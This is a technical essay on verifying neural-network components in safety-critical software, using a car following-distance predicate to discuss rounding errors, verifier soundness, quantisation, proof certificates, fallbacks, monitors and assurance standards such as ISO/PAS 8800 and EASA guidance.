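A neuron may add up thousands of products, and there are about 34 million ways to add just ten numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the order is hard to predict because parallel processors split a sum into parts, libraries switch between several algorithms for the same layer, and some libraries merge layers to save time. ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, doesn't specify an order.

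These differences can change a predicate's answer when the score is close to the threshold. Suppose safe_gap runs in single precision and the gap is exactly 24 m at 12 m/s. The ideal score is 2.5 × 0.12 − 0.3 = 0, so the predicate should return true. But single precision stores 0.12 as a slightly smaller number and 0.3 as a slightly larger one, so the computed score is about −0.00000003 and the predicate returns false. In double precision, the same call returns true.

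Rounding can also make the predicate accept a gap that is too short. At 13 m/s, the single-precision version accepts a gap about two thousandths of a millimetre short of 26 m, so the guarantee that "true" implies d ≥ 2v is strictly false for the deployed network. An error this small won't cause a crash, but in deep networks rounding errors carry over from layer to layer. A learned Bloom filter can also wrongly report a stored key as missing if the key's score changes at all between building and lookup.

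### Sound for the ideal network, unsound for the deployed one

Szász and colleagues define the deployed verification problem formally. Let f(x) be the ideal output and let r(x, E) be the set of outputs that the deployed network may produce in environment E, which includes the hardware, the number format and the order of operations. It is a set because a parallel processor may add in a different order each time. If an output of at least 0 counts as safe and D is the set of inputs to check, the two problems are:

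- Ideal: for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0.
- Deployed: for every x in D that the number format can represent, and every z in r(x, E), z ≥ 0.

For safe_gap, the deployed version of the one-sided guarantee is that whenever d < 2v, every score the hardware might compute is below 0. A verifier that is sound for the ideal network can still be unsound for the deployed one. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it still checks the ideal network.

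Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic, the simplest way to calculate bounds, can miss the result that the deployed code computes. The verifier keeps a lower and an upper bound for each intermediate result, and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. The final interval always contains the ideal result, but the hardware may add the numbers in a different order and get a different result. For example, if the verifier calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, its interval contains only 1, while hardware that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ returns 0. If the verifier uses the same order as the hardware, its interval runs from 0 to 2, which includes both results.

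The lower bound is valid if the verifier adds the numbers in the order that gives the lowest deployed result, and the upper bound is valid if it uses the order that gives the highest. When the hardware always uses one known order, the verifier only has to copy it. When the hardware may use any order, some combination of numbers and order always gives a result outside the interval. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard. Verifiers that track formulas instead of intervals have the same weakness, because they handle a plain sum in nearly the same way.

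Someone who controls the weights can make a network behave differently in one particular environment. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on such networks, with 100 images of handwritten digits:

| What the network's behaviour depends on | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | All eight |
| Order, easy case | None |
| Order, medium case | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
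| Order, hard case | All eight |

The other four verifiers (DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) passed the medium case, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. The hard case never occurred in the eight environments they tried, so missing it is a failure in principle. The easy case did occur. On one graphics processor, the network in that case classified 98.11% of the digits correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time.

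The mismatch can also produce false alarms. Cordeiro and colleagues mention competition benchmarks on which a verifier returned a counterexample that did not exist in the floating-point version of the network.

Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier for networks as deployed, and they expect any such verifier to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. Some of the necessary information about that environment is available. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations to within a tolerance, cites FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which a given combination of software and hardware adds numbers.

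### A safety margin for safe_gap

A programmer can also allow for rounding by requiring a slightly higher score. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error from rounding one result to the nearest available number. In single precision it is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The predicate rounds four times, and within the permitted ranges 2.5·x1 is at most 2.5 and x2 is at most 1:

| Step | Largest effect on the score |
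|---|---|
| Dividing d by 200 | 2.5u |
| Multiplying by 2.5 | 2.5u |
| Dividing v by 40 | 1u |
| Subtracting | 2.5u |

The total is 8.5u plus some far smaller terms, so 9u, or about 0.00000054, is a safe bound. If safe_gap returns true only when the computed score is at least 0.000001, the ideal score must be above 0, so d ≥ 2v. The margin changes almost none of the predicate's results, because it rejects only those safe gaps that exceed the minimum by less than about an eighth of a millimetre. A caller that makes an emergency stop on "false" needs the margin on the other side of 0, and should stop only when the computed score is below −0.000001.

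Half precision keeps only 11 significant bits, so it needs a much larger margin. At that precision 9u is about 0.0044, which corresponds to 35 cm of distance, and rounding the sensor readings adds to that.

The same approach works for a larger network if someone can prove a bound m on its total rounding error. If the program returns true for scores of at least t, the verifier checks the ideal network with the threshold t − m.

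### Certification that allows for rounding

Calculating such a bound for a whole network is harder, because errors from one layer affect the next. Murray (2026) does this for classifiers in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The method certifies that the deployed network gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a given input x.

The network's lead is the winning class's score minus a rival's, and a Lipschitz constant L limits how much the lead can change per unit of distance. The ideal network keeps its answer within a distance ε of x if the lead at x is more than L·ε. In safe_gap, the score serves as the lead, and L is √(2.5² + 1²), or about 2.69, for normalised inputs. A score of 0.125 therefore can't fall to 0 within a distance of 0.046.

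The deployed network has no such constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's argument therefore passes through the ideal network:

1. The ideal lead at x is at most E₁ below the deployed lead at x.
2. The ideal lead at any nearby input is at most L·ε below the ideal lead at x.
3. The deployed lead at that nearby input is at most E₂ below the ideal one.

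The answer is certain to stay the same if

deployed lead at x − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The certifier calculates E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. If a layer's input is off by at most D, its output is off by at most αD + β, where α is roughly the most the layer can amplify an input error and β is the rounding error the layer adds. When a neuron adds n products in a known precision, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, whatever order the hardware adds them in. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, this bound is about 6, while the actual error is 1. The certifier also checks that no intermediate result is too large for the number format.

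The table gives the share of test inputs certified in single precision for four of the six networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment and used the measured differences to tighten the bounds.

| Test data | Ideal network | Deployed network | Deployed, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
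| Particle physics | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Each check took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. In half precision, the method certified nothing. Murray compares the method with ERAN, a toolkit that includes DeepPoly. Murray considers ERAN the only other public verifier that is sound for floating-point execution on networks of this size, but the tests by Szász and colleagues cast doubt on that soundness. Even when Murray counted only part of ERAN's rounding error, ERAN's verified accuracy on four of five image sets fell to between 1% and 70% of the figure for the ideal network.

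Murray also measured how much rounding matters in practice by searching for false certificates from an older certifier. That certifier calculates with exact fractions, and Tobler and colleagues had proved it correct, but only for the ideal network. For normally trained single-precision networks, the search found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none for any test image at the usual distances of 0.14 to 0.3. For networks with deliberately altered weights, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for digits and 7.9% of those for photographs. Rounding therefore seems to be a minor problem for an honestly trained single-precision network but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

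The new method also has gaps. Murray checked the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory doesn't cover merged layers or specialised chips. Murray had to avoid running the networks in TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, because it replaces the tiniest single-precision numbers with 0.

### Fixed-point arithmetic and quantisation

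Another option is to replace floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every value as a whole number of small units, such as centimetres. Sums of whole numbers are exact unless they overflow, so their order doesn't matter. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to soundly verify deployed networks, because the remaining rounding error has a known bound.

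For safe_gap, let D be the distance d rounded to whole centimetres and V the speed v rounded to whole centimetres per second. The ideal score has the same sign as d − 2v, and the program can calculate D − 2V exactly. Rounding the inputs changes this difference by at most 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 cm. If the predicate returns true only when D − 2V is at least 2, then "true" implies d ≥ 2v on any processor.

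Developers more often make a network smaller and faster by using whole numbers, which is called quantisation. This rounds the trained constants too. If the available values are 0.2 apart, 2.5 must round to 2.4 or 2.6, and 2.6 makes safe_gap accept unsafe gaps. A proof about the original network doesn't apply to the quantised one, so the developer has to verify the quantised network itself. Cordeiro and colleagues describe tools for this, which need different methods from the mainstream verifiers. Vehicle still assumes real numbers, although deployed networks use between 4 and 32 bits per number. Daggitt and colleagues call the best way to handle quantisation an open problem.

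### Tying a proof to the right file

A proof is also useless if the program runs a different network from the one the developer verified. Vehicle guards against this with a proof cache, which stores the verifier's results with the location and hash of every network and dataset used. The theorem prover Agda may recheck a developer's work several times a minute, and running the verifier each time would take too long, so Agda calls Vehicle to compare the stored hashes with those of the current files. If someone has retrained the network and overwritten the file, the comparison fails, and so does the proof about the whole program.

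The hash doesn't cover preprocessing code outside the file. If a programmer changes the caller to divide speeds by 60, the network file stays the same and Agda still accepts the proof, but safe_gap now accepts unsafe gaps. If the normalisation is moved into the network file, both the hash and the proof cover it. The hash also doesn't determine the precision or the order of additions, and it gives no protection if the program runs a converted copy of the file.

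The theorem can also change. In an early description of Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues noted that a careless or malicious user could edit the theorem's statement in Agda without Vehicle detecting the change.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) describe in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* how Vehicle now also works with the theorem provers Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The Isabelle version has no proof cache yet. Like Agda, the new provers accept the requirement on the network as an axiom or an assumption, without proving it themselves.

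The Rocq file printed in that paper shows the risk. The car in the crosswind normalises a reading x as (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq definition omits the brackets, giving x + 4/8. Both formulas give 0.5 at 0 m, but at 2 m the correct one gives 0.75 and the Rocq one gives 2.5. Rocq would therefore assume a requirement that no verifier had checked, and it could not detect the error because it has no access to the network's weights.

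### Proof certificates

A proof certificate reduces how much software a user has to trust. The verifier produces evidence for its answer, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, examines it. A counterexample needs no further evidence, but to show that none exists, the verifier Marabou relies on the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some of them can always be multiplied by positive numbers and added together to give an obvious contradiction.

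A counterexample to the guarantee for safe_gap would have to satisfy both of these:

```
2.5 x1 - x2  >= 0      (the predicate returns true)
0.4 x2 - x1  >  0      (the gap is too short)
```

Multiplying the second line by 2.5 and adding it to the first gives 0 > 0, which is impossible. The certificate is the two multipliers, 1 and 2.5, and the checker only has to multiply and add. If the verifier split the problem into cases, the certificate is a tree with a set of multipliers for each case.

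Marabou's original checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect it too. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a checker in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic, and proved it correct. The exact arithmetic makes it slower. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

Komendantskaya wants to extend this to whole hybrid programs. Proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, originally meant a program that comes with a safety proof the recipient can check. Proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code would combine the hybrid program with proofs of all three lemmas in one consistent environment. A theorem prover that checked the certificate itself could have detected the missing brackets, because the certificate would not match the requirement. Vehicle can't yet import certificates, but its developers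 plan to add this.

*TorchLean* (2026) does part of this in the theorem prover Lean. It treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks their results with a small program. It also includes a model of standard single-precision arithmetic that can run networks, but users still have to trust that the hardware's arithmetic matches that model.

### Verifying the verifiers

A certificate supports only one of a verifier's answers, whereas a proof that the verifier is correct would cover all of them. Mature verifiers are too large and complex to prove correct, so researchers have begun with smaller tools and individual parts. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, verified one part of a tool called VERAPAK. VERAPAK divides the inputs into boxes, passes each box to an outside verifier, and divides the box further if the verifier can't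 reach an answer. If a division lost part of a box, VERAPAK could declare a network safe without examining every input.

The team modelled the dividing algorithm in Dafny, a language for verified programs. They proved that the smaller boxes always fill the original one without overlapping, and that the process ends. The proof that it ends relies on the limits of floating-point numbers, which prevent a computer from dividing a box forever. The proof about the boxes assumes exact real numbers, but VERAPAK itself is written in Python and rounds its numbers.

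To check that the two match, Davis and colleagues ran the Python code on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violations. Their test ignores small differences to avoid false alarms from rounding, so it would also miss a very thin gap between two boxes. For example, if the published algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten parts in double precision, the sixth part ends at 0.6 and the seventh begins at 0.6000000000000001. No double-precision number lies between these values, so a deployed network using that format could never receive an input from the gap. The ideal network could, and the guarantees from the verifiers that VERAPAK calls mostly apply to the ideal network.

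## What should the program do when a check fails, and what evidence justifies relying on it?

When a range check, start-up test or runtime monitor reports a problem, the car is still moving, so the program needs a fallback, a response to use when it can't rely on the network's answer. The right fallback depends mostly on the caller, because the same response can be harmless in one part of a program and dangerous in another.

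### Possible fallbacks

The table shows how each fallback affects two callers of safe_gap. One accelerates on "true" and brakes otherwise, and the other makes an emergency stop on "false".

| Fallback | Caller that accelerates on "true" | Caller that stops on "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an error | Crashes unless it handles the error | Crashes unless it handles the error |
| Return "unknown" | Needs a third branch | Needs a third branch |
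| Return "false" | Brakes | Makes an emergency stop |
| Return "true" | Accelerates, perhaps towards a car | Carries on |
| Use a simpler component | Acts on that component's answer | Acts on that component's answer |
| Ask the driver | Has to wait | Has to wait |

Raising an error suits a program that can safely stop, such as a script that analyses recorded drives overnight. In a car, an unhandled error ends the control program while the car is still travelling at, say, 20 m/s.

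Returning "unknown" gives the caller the most information, but only a caller written to handle three answers can use it. If a Python programmer represents "unknown" as None, an "if" statement treats it as false, so the first caller brakes and the second makes an emergency stop. If the programmer uses the text "unknown" instead, Python treats it as true and the first caller accelerates. A compiler that requires a branch for every possible answer prevents both mistakes.

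A predicate can also return an answer that nobody intended. Sensor software often reports a missing reading as NaN ("not a number"), and any "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false. If a missing reading makes the score NaN, the test "score ≥ 0" fails and safe_gap returns "false". A range check that rejects d if it is below 0 or above 200 also lets NaN through, because both comparisons are false, whereas a check that accepts d only if it lies between 0 and 200 rejects it.

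### Handing over to something simpler

Control engineers developed the Simplex design in the 1990s. A complex controller, here the neural network, normally runs the system, while a simple controller with a safety proof stands by. A switch hands over control while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s and the simple controller brakes at 4 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car travels up to 2 m between checks, so the switch has to act while the gap is still at least 52 m, even if the network has not yet made an obvious error.

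Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, apply a similar design to a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. A simple monitor reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent the battery from overheating uncontrollably. This design is attractive because engineers can build the monitor to a high safety standard with ordinary methods. But Skoglund and colleagues point out that the monitor must be able to intervene for every way the network can fail. Otherwise safety still depends partly on the network, and someone has to produce evidence that the network can be relied on for that part.

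The switch also needs a rule for when to trust the network. Grese and Pasareanu suggest one in *Verification of the learned model*. Their method groups training examples with the same label, then uses a verifier to find a radius around each group's centre within which the network always gives the same answer. A program could rely on the network inside these regions and use the fallback elsewhere. As with the rules that Prophecy proves, the network's answer inside a region could still be wrong.

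A fallback must not depend on whatever caused the problem. If a faulty sensor reports a distance of 2,000 m, replacing the network with the exact rule d ≥ 2v doesn't help, because the rule also returns "true". The program needs a second sensor or a response that doesn't use the distance reading, such as easing off the accelerator.

### Asking a person

A person is a good fallback when there is time. A database filter can set doubtful rows aside for a clerk, and a service that sorts patients' messages can pass unclear ones to a nurse. Driving often doesn't allow time for this. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 m at 20 m/s, and a driver who wasn't watching the road needs longer. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that traditional safety engineering counts on a responsible person to take over, but that emergency braking needs reactions much faster than a human's.

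EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, warns that a human placed "in the loop" also needs a workable role, which includes training, clear alerts, and a way to override the system and recover from its mistakes.

### When the cautious answer is dangerous

The cautious answer, "false", can cause a rear-end collision if the caller responds with an emergency stop. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m apart. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m. The driver behind travels 30 m before reacting and another 25 m while braking equally hard. That is 55 m in total, but only 20 + 25 = 45 m is available, so the cars collide.

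If the first car instead slows at 2 m/s², it needs 100 m to stop, which gives the following driver plenty of room. Slowing gently is a better fallback when an answer is merely doubtful, provided the road ahead allows it. The caller has to choose between the two fallbacks, because safe_gap has no input for the car behind.

Car makers already treat unwanted braking as a serious hazard. ISO 26262, the standard covering malfunctions in vehicle electronics, rates hazards from A to D, with D the most serious. Hazards that need no special safety measures are labelled QM ("quality management"). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) places some kinds of unintended braking in class C, and some kinds of unwanted deceleration in class D, along with an airbag that inflates for no reason.

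### Most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is out of distribution. A monitor detects 95% of these inputs but also raises an alarm for 5% of familiar ones, which is the usual setting in benchmarks of detectors. Out of a million calls:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of distribution | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

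Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms (1.9%) are real, even though the monitor seems accurate. Familiar inputs are so common that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces far more alarms than the rare foreign inputs do. If safe_gap runs ten times a second, the monitor raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour.

With about 53 false alarms for every real one, the fallback is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 53 times as much harm on a real alarm as it causes on a false one. Leaving a slightly longer gap might meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a busy road would not. A driver who had to confirm every alarm would soon stop reading them.

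The monitor would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real while it still caught 95% of foreign inputs. A developer can try to reach that rate by requiring three alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.05³, or about 0.01%, the detection rate would fall to 86%, and 87% of the triple alarms would be real. But the errors are far from independent, because a shadow that causes an error in one camera frame is usually still there in the next. Waiting for two more readings also takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 4 m.

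The share of alarms that are real also changes with conditions. On a winter day when 1 input in 10 is out of distribution, 68% of the same monitor's alarms are real. The program could therefore respond more strongly to an alarm when a thermometer reads below freezing.

### Correcting the estimate instead of rejecting it

A program can sometimes act on the most dangerous situation consistent with a network's output, rather than trust or discard that output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) takes this approach and tests it on a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. Two networks use camera images to estimate the distance to the car ahead and the following car's position and direction in its lane.

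The method builds on perception contracts, which give the possible estimates for each true state. The program needs the reverse, the possible true states for each estimate, which Miao and colleagues call the preimage of the contract. They learn it from data:

1. Before deployment, drive the simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and record 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states.
2. Train a second network to predict the true state from the estimate. Its weights are random variables, so running it repeatedly on one estimate gives a set of different states.
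3. During operation, generate this set for each new estimate and discard the states from which the controller couldn't keep the car safe anyway.
4. Choose the riskiest remaining state, meaning the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane, and give it to the controller as if it were the true state.

Suppose the camera network reports a gap of 50 m at 20 m/s. In clear weather, the set might run from 46 to 53 m, so the program passes 46 m to safe_gap, which returns "true". In fog, the set might run from 37 to 58 m, so the program passes 37 m and safe_gap returns "false". The car becomes more cautious as the estimates become less certain, without any alarm.

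Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe on two conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition suits following distance better than lane position. Braking hard enough for a 37 m gap is also hard enough for a 50 m gap, but steering right is safe near the left edge of the lane and dangerous near the right edge, so a single number for distance from the centre can't rank the two positions by risk.

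The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the two networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies; in the other 45, it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe.

In the remaining 12, according to the logs, the true state had at some point been outside the learned set, so the first condition failed. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. One controller accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for three, while the third was safe in all 15 of its difficult scenarios. So a set that misses the true state probably doesn't always lead to an accident, and some controllers may leave more room for error.

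In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average to finish than a car with perfect perception. The uncorrected car isn't a useful baseline because its runs ended in a violation. In clear weather, where the car didn't need the correction, the extra time was still about 2.6%.

### Assurance cases

The evidence for relying on safe_gap now comes from very different places, including proofs, start-up tests, measured error rates and monitors. Engineers combine such evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, many call it a safety case. A small one for the car might read:

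```
Claim: on a dry road, the car accelerates only at gaps of two seconds or more
  The program accelerates only on "true"        evidence: program analysis
  "True" implies d >= 2v                        evidence: verifier's proof
  d is never more than 2 m too long, and the
    program subtracts 2 m before the call       evidence: measured distances
  Assumption: the road is dry                   evidence: rain and slip sensors
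```

The layout shows that the argument is weakest where it depends on the measured distances and on sensors that could miss a patch of ice. The proof of the second line is exact, but it does not establish the claim at the top by itself.

A real case is far larger. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes one that follows development phase by phase. For requirements analysis alone, the case needs a report that validates the requirements and another that scores the dataset's quality.

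### What the sector guidance asks for

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known method for assuring the safety of machine learning, developed at the University of York. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage provides a pattern for one part of the safety case and a process for producing the evidence. AMLAS is voluntary and not tied to one industry.

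For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the second of which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. ISO explains in the introduction to an August 2024 draft that uses of AI are too varied, and change too quickly, for detailed requirements. Each project must therefore build its own assurance argument.

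For aviation, EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The table compares the provisions of the three documents.

| | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA, second issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Describe the system and its environment before setting requirements | Refine the definition of the input space | Define the range of each operating parameter and how the parameters depend on each other, and have experts review both |
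| Data | Show that data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Manage datasets through a life cycle, from safety analysis to maintenance | Show that data are complete, representative and traceable, and keep training, validation and test data separate |
| Preprocessing | Record it in a log of how the data were produced | Treat ordinary preprocessing code under ISO 26262 | Document every operation, including changes of units and scaling |
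| Monitoring | Check during operation that the assumptions still hold | Re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically | Monitor inputs, outputs and confidence, and record the results |

EASA's guidance is the most specific about the problems that affect safe_gap. It gives the formulas for min-max scaling and standardisation, and covers preprocessing in development and in operation. It also calls for a monitor that checks the range and distribution of the inputs.

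EASA suggests assessing whether data are complete by dividing the input space into boxes and counting the examples in each. For safe_gap, boxes of 10 m by 2 m/s would make a grid of 400 boxes. An empty box would reveal a missing combination, such as short gaps at high speed. But the grid covers only the parameters that somebody thought to include, so every box could contain examples even if all of them came from dry roads.

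Under ISO/PAS 8800, two standards apply to the same predicate. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model, while ISO 26262 covers preprocessing code that contains no AI. The two divisions in safe_gap therefore need different evidence than the network they feed does. A normalisation mismatch lies on the boundary between the two standards, since the divisions and the network can each be correct when checked separately. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how reviewers check that every dataset requirement traces back to a requirement on the AI system. For instance, a demand for more examples above 30 m/s should trace back to the requirement that safe_gap works up to 40 m/s.

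Both documents leave hard questions to the developer. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each component, which it argues nobody has done for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions without constant supervision. A limit on crashes per kilometre doesn't show how often safe_gap may be wrong, because most wrong answers cause no crash. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) makes a similar complaint that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them.

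### Where the documents stand in 2026

None of this guidance is settled. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, after abandoning two preliminary projects for a multi-part successor. The 2024 edition remains in force. According to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, work began on 2 June 2026 on a technical report that applies the PAS to particular uses.

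EASA presents its second issue as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue in June and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds more kinds of AI and covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Binding rules are being developed separately. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation.

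### A contract for safe_gap

The contract below is for a caller that subtracts 2 m from the measured distance before the call and accelerates on "true". It assumes the correct network, the one with 2.5. The first five clauses are preconditions and the last three are guarantees.

| Clause | Evidence | What stays uncovered | What voids the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs are in metres and metres per second | Test: readings compared with known distances and speeds | A later change in the sensor's settings | New sensor or sensor software |
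| d is from 0 to 200 and v from 0 to 40 | Monitor: range check on the raw values | Wrong readings within the range | Clipping before the check, or new limits |
| The program divides by 200 and 40 exactly once | Test: known scores replayed at start-up | Faults that begin after start-up | Edited preprocessing, or constants recalculated in retraining |
| The measured distance is at most 2 m too long | Statistic: errors on test drives | Conditions missing from those drives, and errors in speed | New sensor, new mounting position or retrained camera network |
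| The road is dry | Monitor: rain and wheel-slip sensors | Ice that the car hasn't reached yet | New sensors, or use in a different climate |
| "True" implies d ≥ 2v | Proof: verifier's result, with a margin for rounding | Whether two seconds is enough | Retraining, quantisation, lower precision or a lower threshold |
| At least 95% of safe gaps get "true" | Statistic: labelled test drives | Traffic unlike the test drives | Retraining, a higher threshold, or a new mix of speeds and gaps |
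| A failed check returns "unknown", and the caller slows gently | Test: deliberate faults | Faults that no check detects | A new caller, or a new way of representing "unknown" |

The caller that makes an emergency stop on "false" can't use this contract, because it needs the opposite guarantee and a limit on how much the measured distance can underestimate the true distance.

The second and last clauses are easy to overestimate. Skoglund and colleagues list four typical sensor failures: readings leave the valid range, shift by a constant amount, oscillate, or get stuck at a valid value. A range check reliably detects only the first. If the distance sensor freezes at 50 m while the real gap shrinks to 15 m, every call passes the check and returns "true" at 20 m/s. Skoglund and colleagues recommend fault injection, feeding the system artificial faults to see how it reacts. Freezing the distance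 reading in a test drive would reveal the problem, and comparing the sensor with a second one could then catch it during operation.

The last column lists what to repeat after a change. Retraining invalidates the proof and the 95% figure, and may invalidate the start-up test if the constants change, but the evidence about units and wet roads still holds. If the sensor moves from the windscreen to the bumper, the proof still holds but the measured distances don't.

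American law on medical devices offers a model for handling such changes. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. In its guidance for AI devices, the agency asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks.

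A plan for safe_gap might allow retraining on new dry-road data if the verifier again proves that "true" implies d ≥ 2v, the start-up test passes with updated scores, and the predicate still returns "true" for at least 95% of safe gaps. The plan would not cover replacing the measured distance with a camera image, because nobody could repeat the proof.

### Complete on paper, wrong in fact

A contract can have evidence in every row and still describe an unsafe car. Rueß and Burton attribute this to gaps between what people want from a system and what they manage to specify. They argue that when the environment is too complex to describe fully, there is less reason to believe that the statements in an assurance case reflect the safety actually achieved.

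The best-known example, which predates modern AI, is a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger. Many of those involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

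Abbaspour and colleagues describe how a classification can have a similar effect. They analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. An AI component judges whether the road is suitable, and a wrong "yes" could lead a driver to let go when the car still needs steering. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this as QM, because the driver remains responsible, and required no safe state. Many engineers would stop there. A second analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same event could cause severe injuries and was not easy to control. (The example then simply assumes that the remaining risk is too high, so it shows how a hazard can escape attention but not how large this one is.)

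Defenders of assurance cases reply that the argument should be tested as well as the system. An annex to the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 attaches separate confidence arguments to individual assumptions, inferences and pieces of evidence. For safe_gap, a reviewer would ask what reason there is to believe that the wheel-slip sensor detects ice in time. Skoglund and colleagues propose independent assessors, who have less reason than the developers to assume that the system is safe. Using them would counter the attitude that Haddon-Cave criticised, provided they run their own tests and don't just read reports.

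Another reply is to keep comparing the contract with what happens in use. EASA asks for recordings detailed enough to detect deviations from expected behaviour and to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around each one. If the contract specifies "true" for 95% of safe gaps and the recordings show 80%, that clause is false, even if the original test results were good. The comparison needs an independent measurement of the true gap, because the program's distance readings can't be used to check themselves.

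These replies are convincing for clauses that an observation could contradict. They help much less with a hazard that nobody wrote down, because reviewers have no clause to question and the recordings may not include the relevant quantity. For example, a recording of d and v contains no information about ice.
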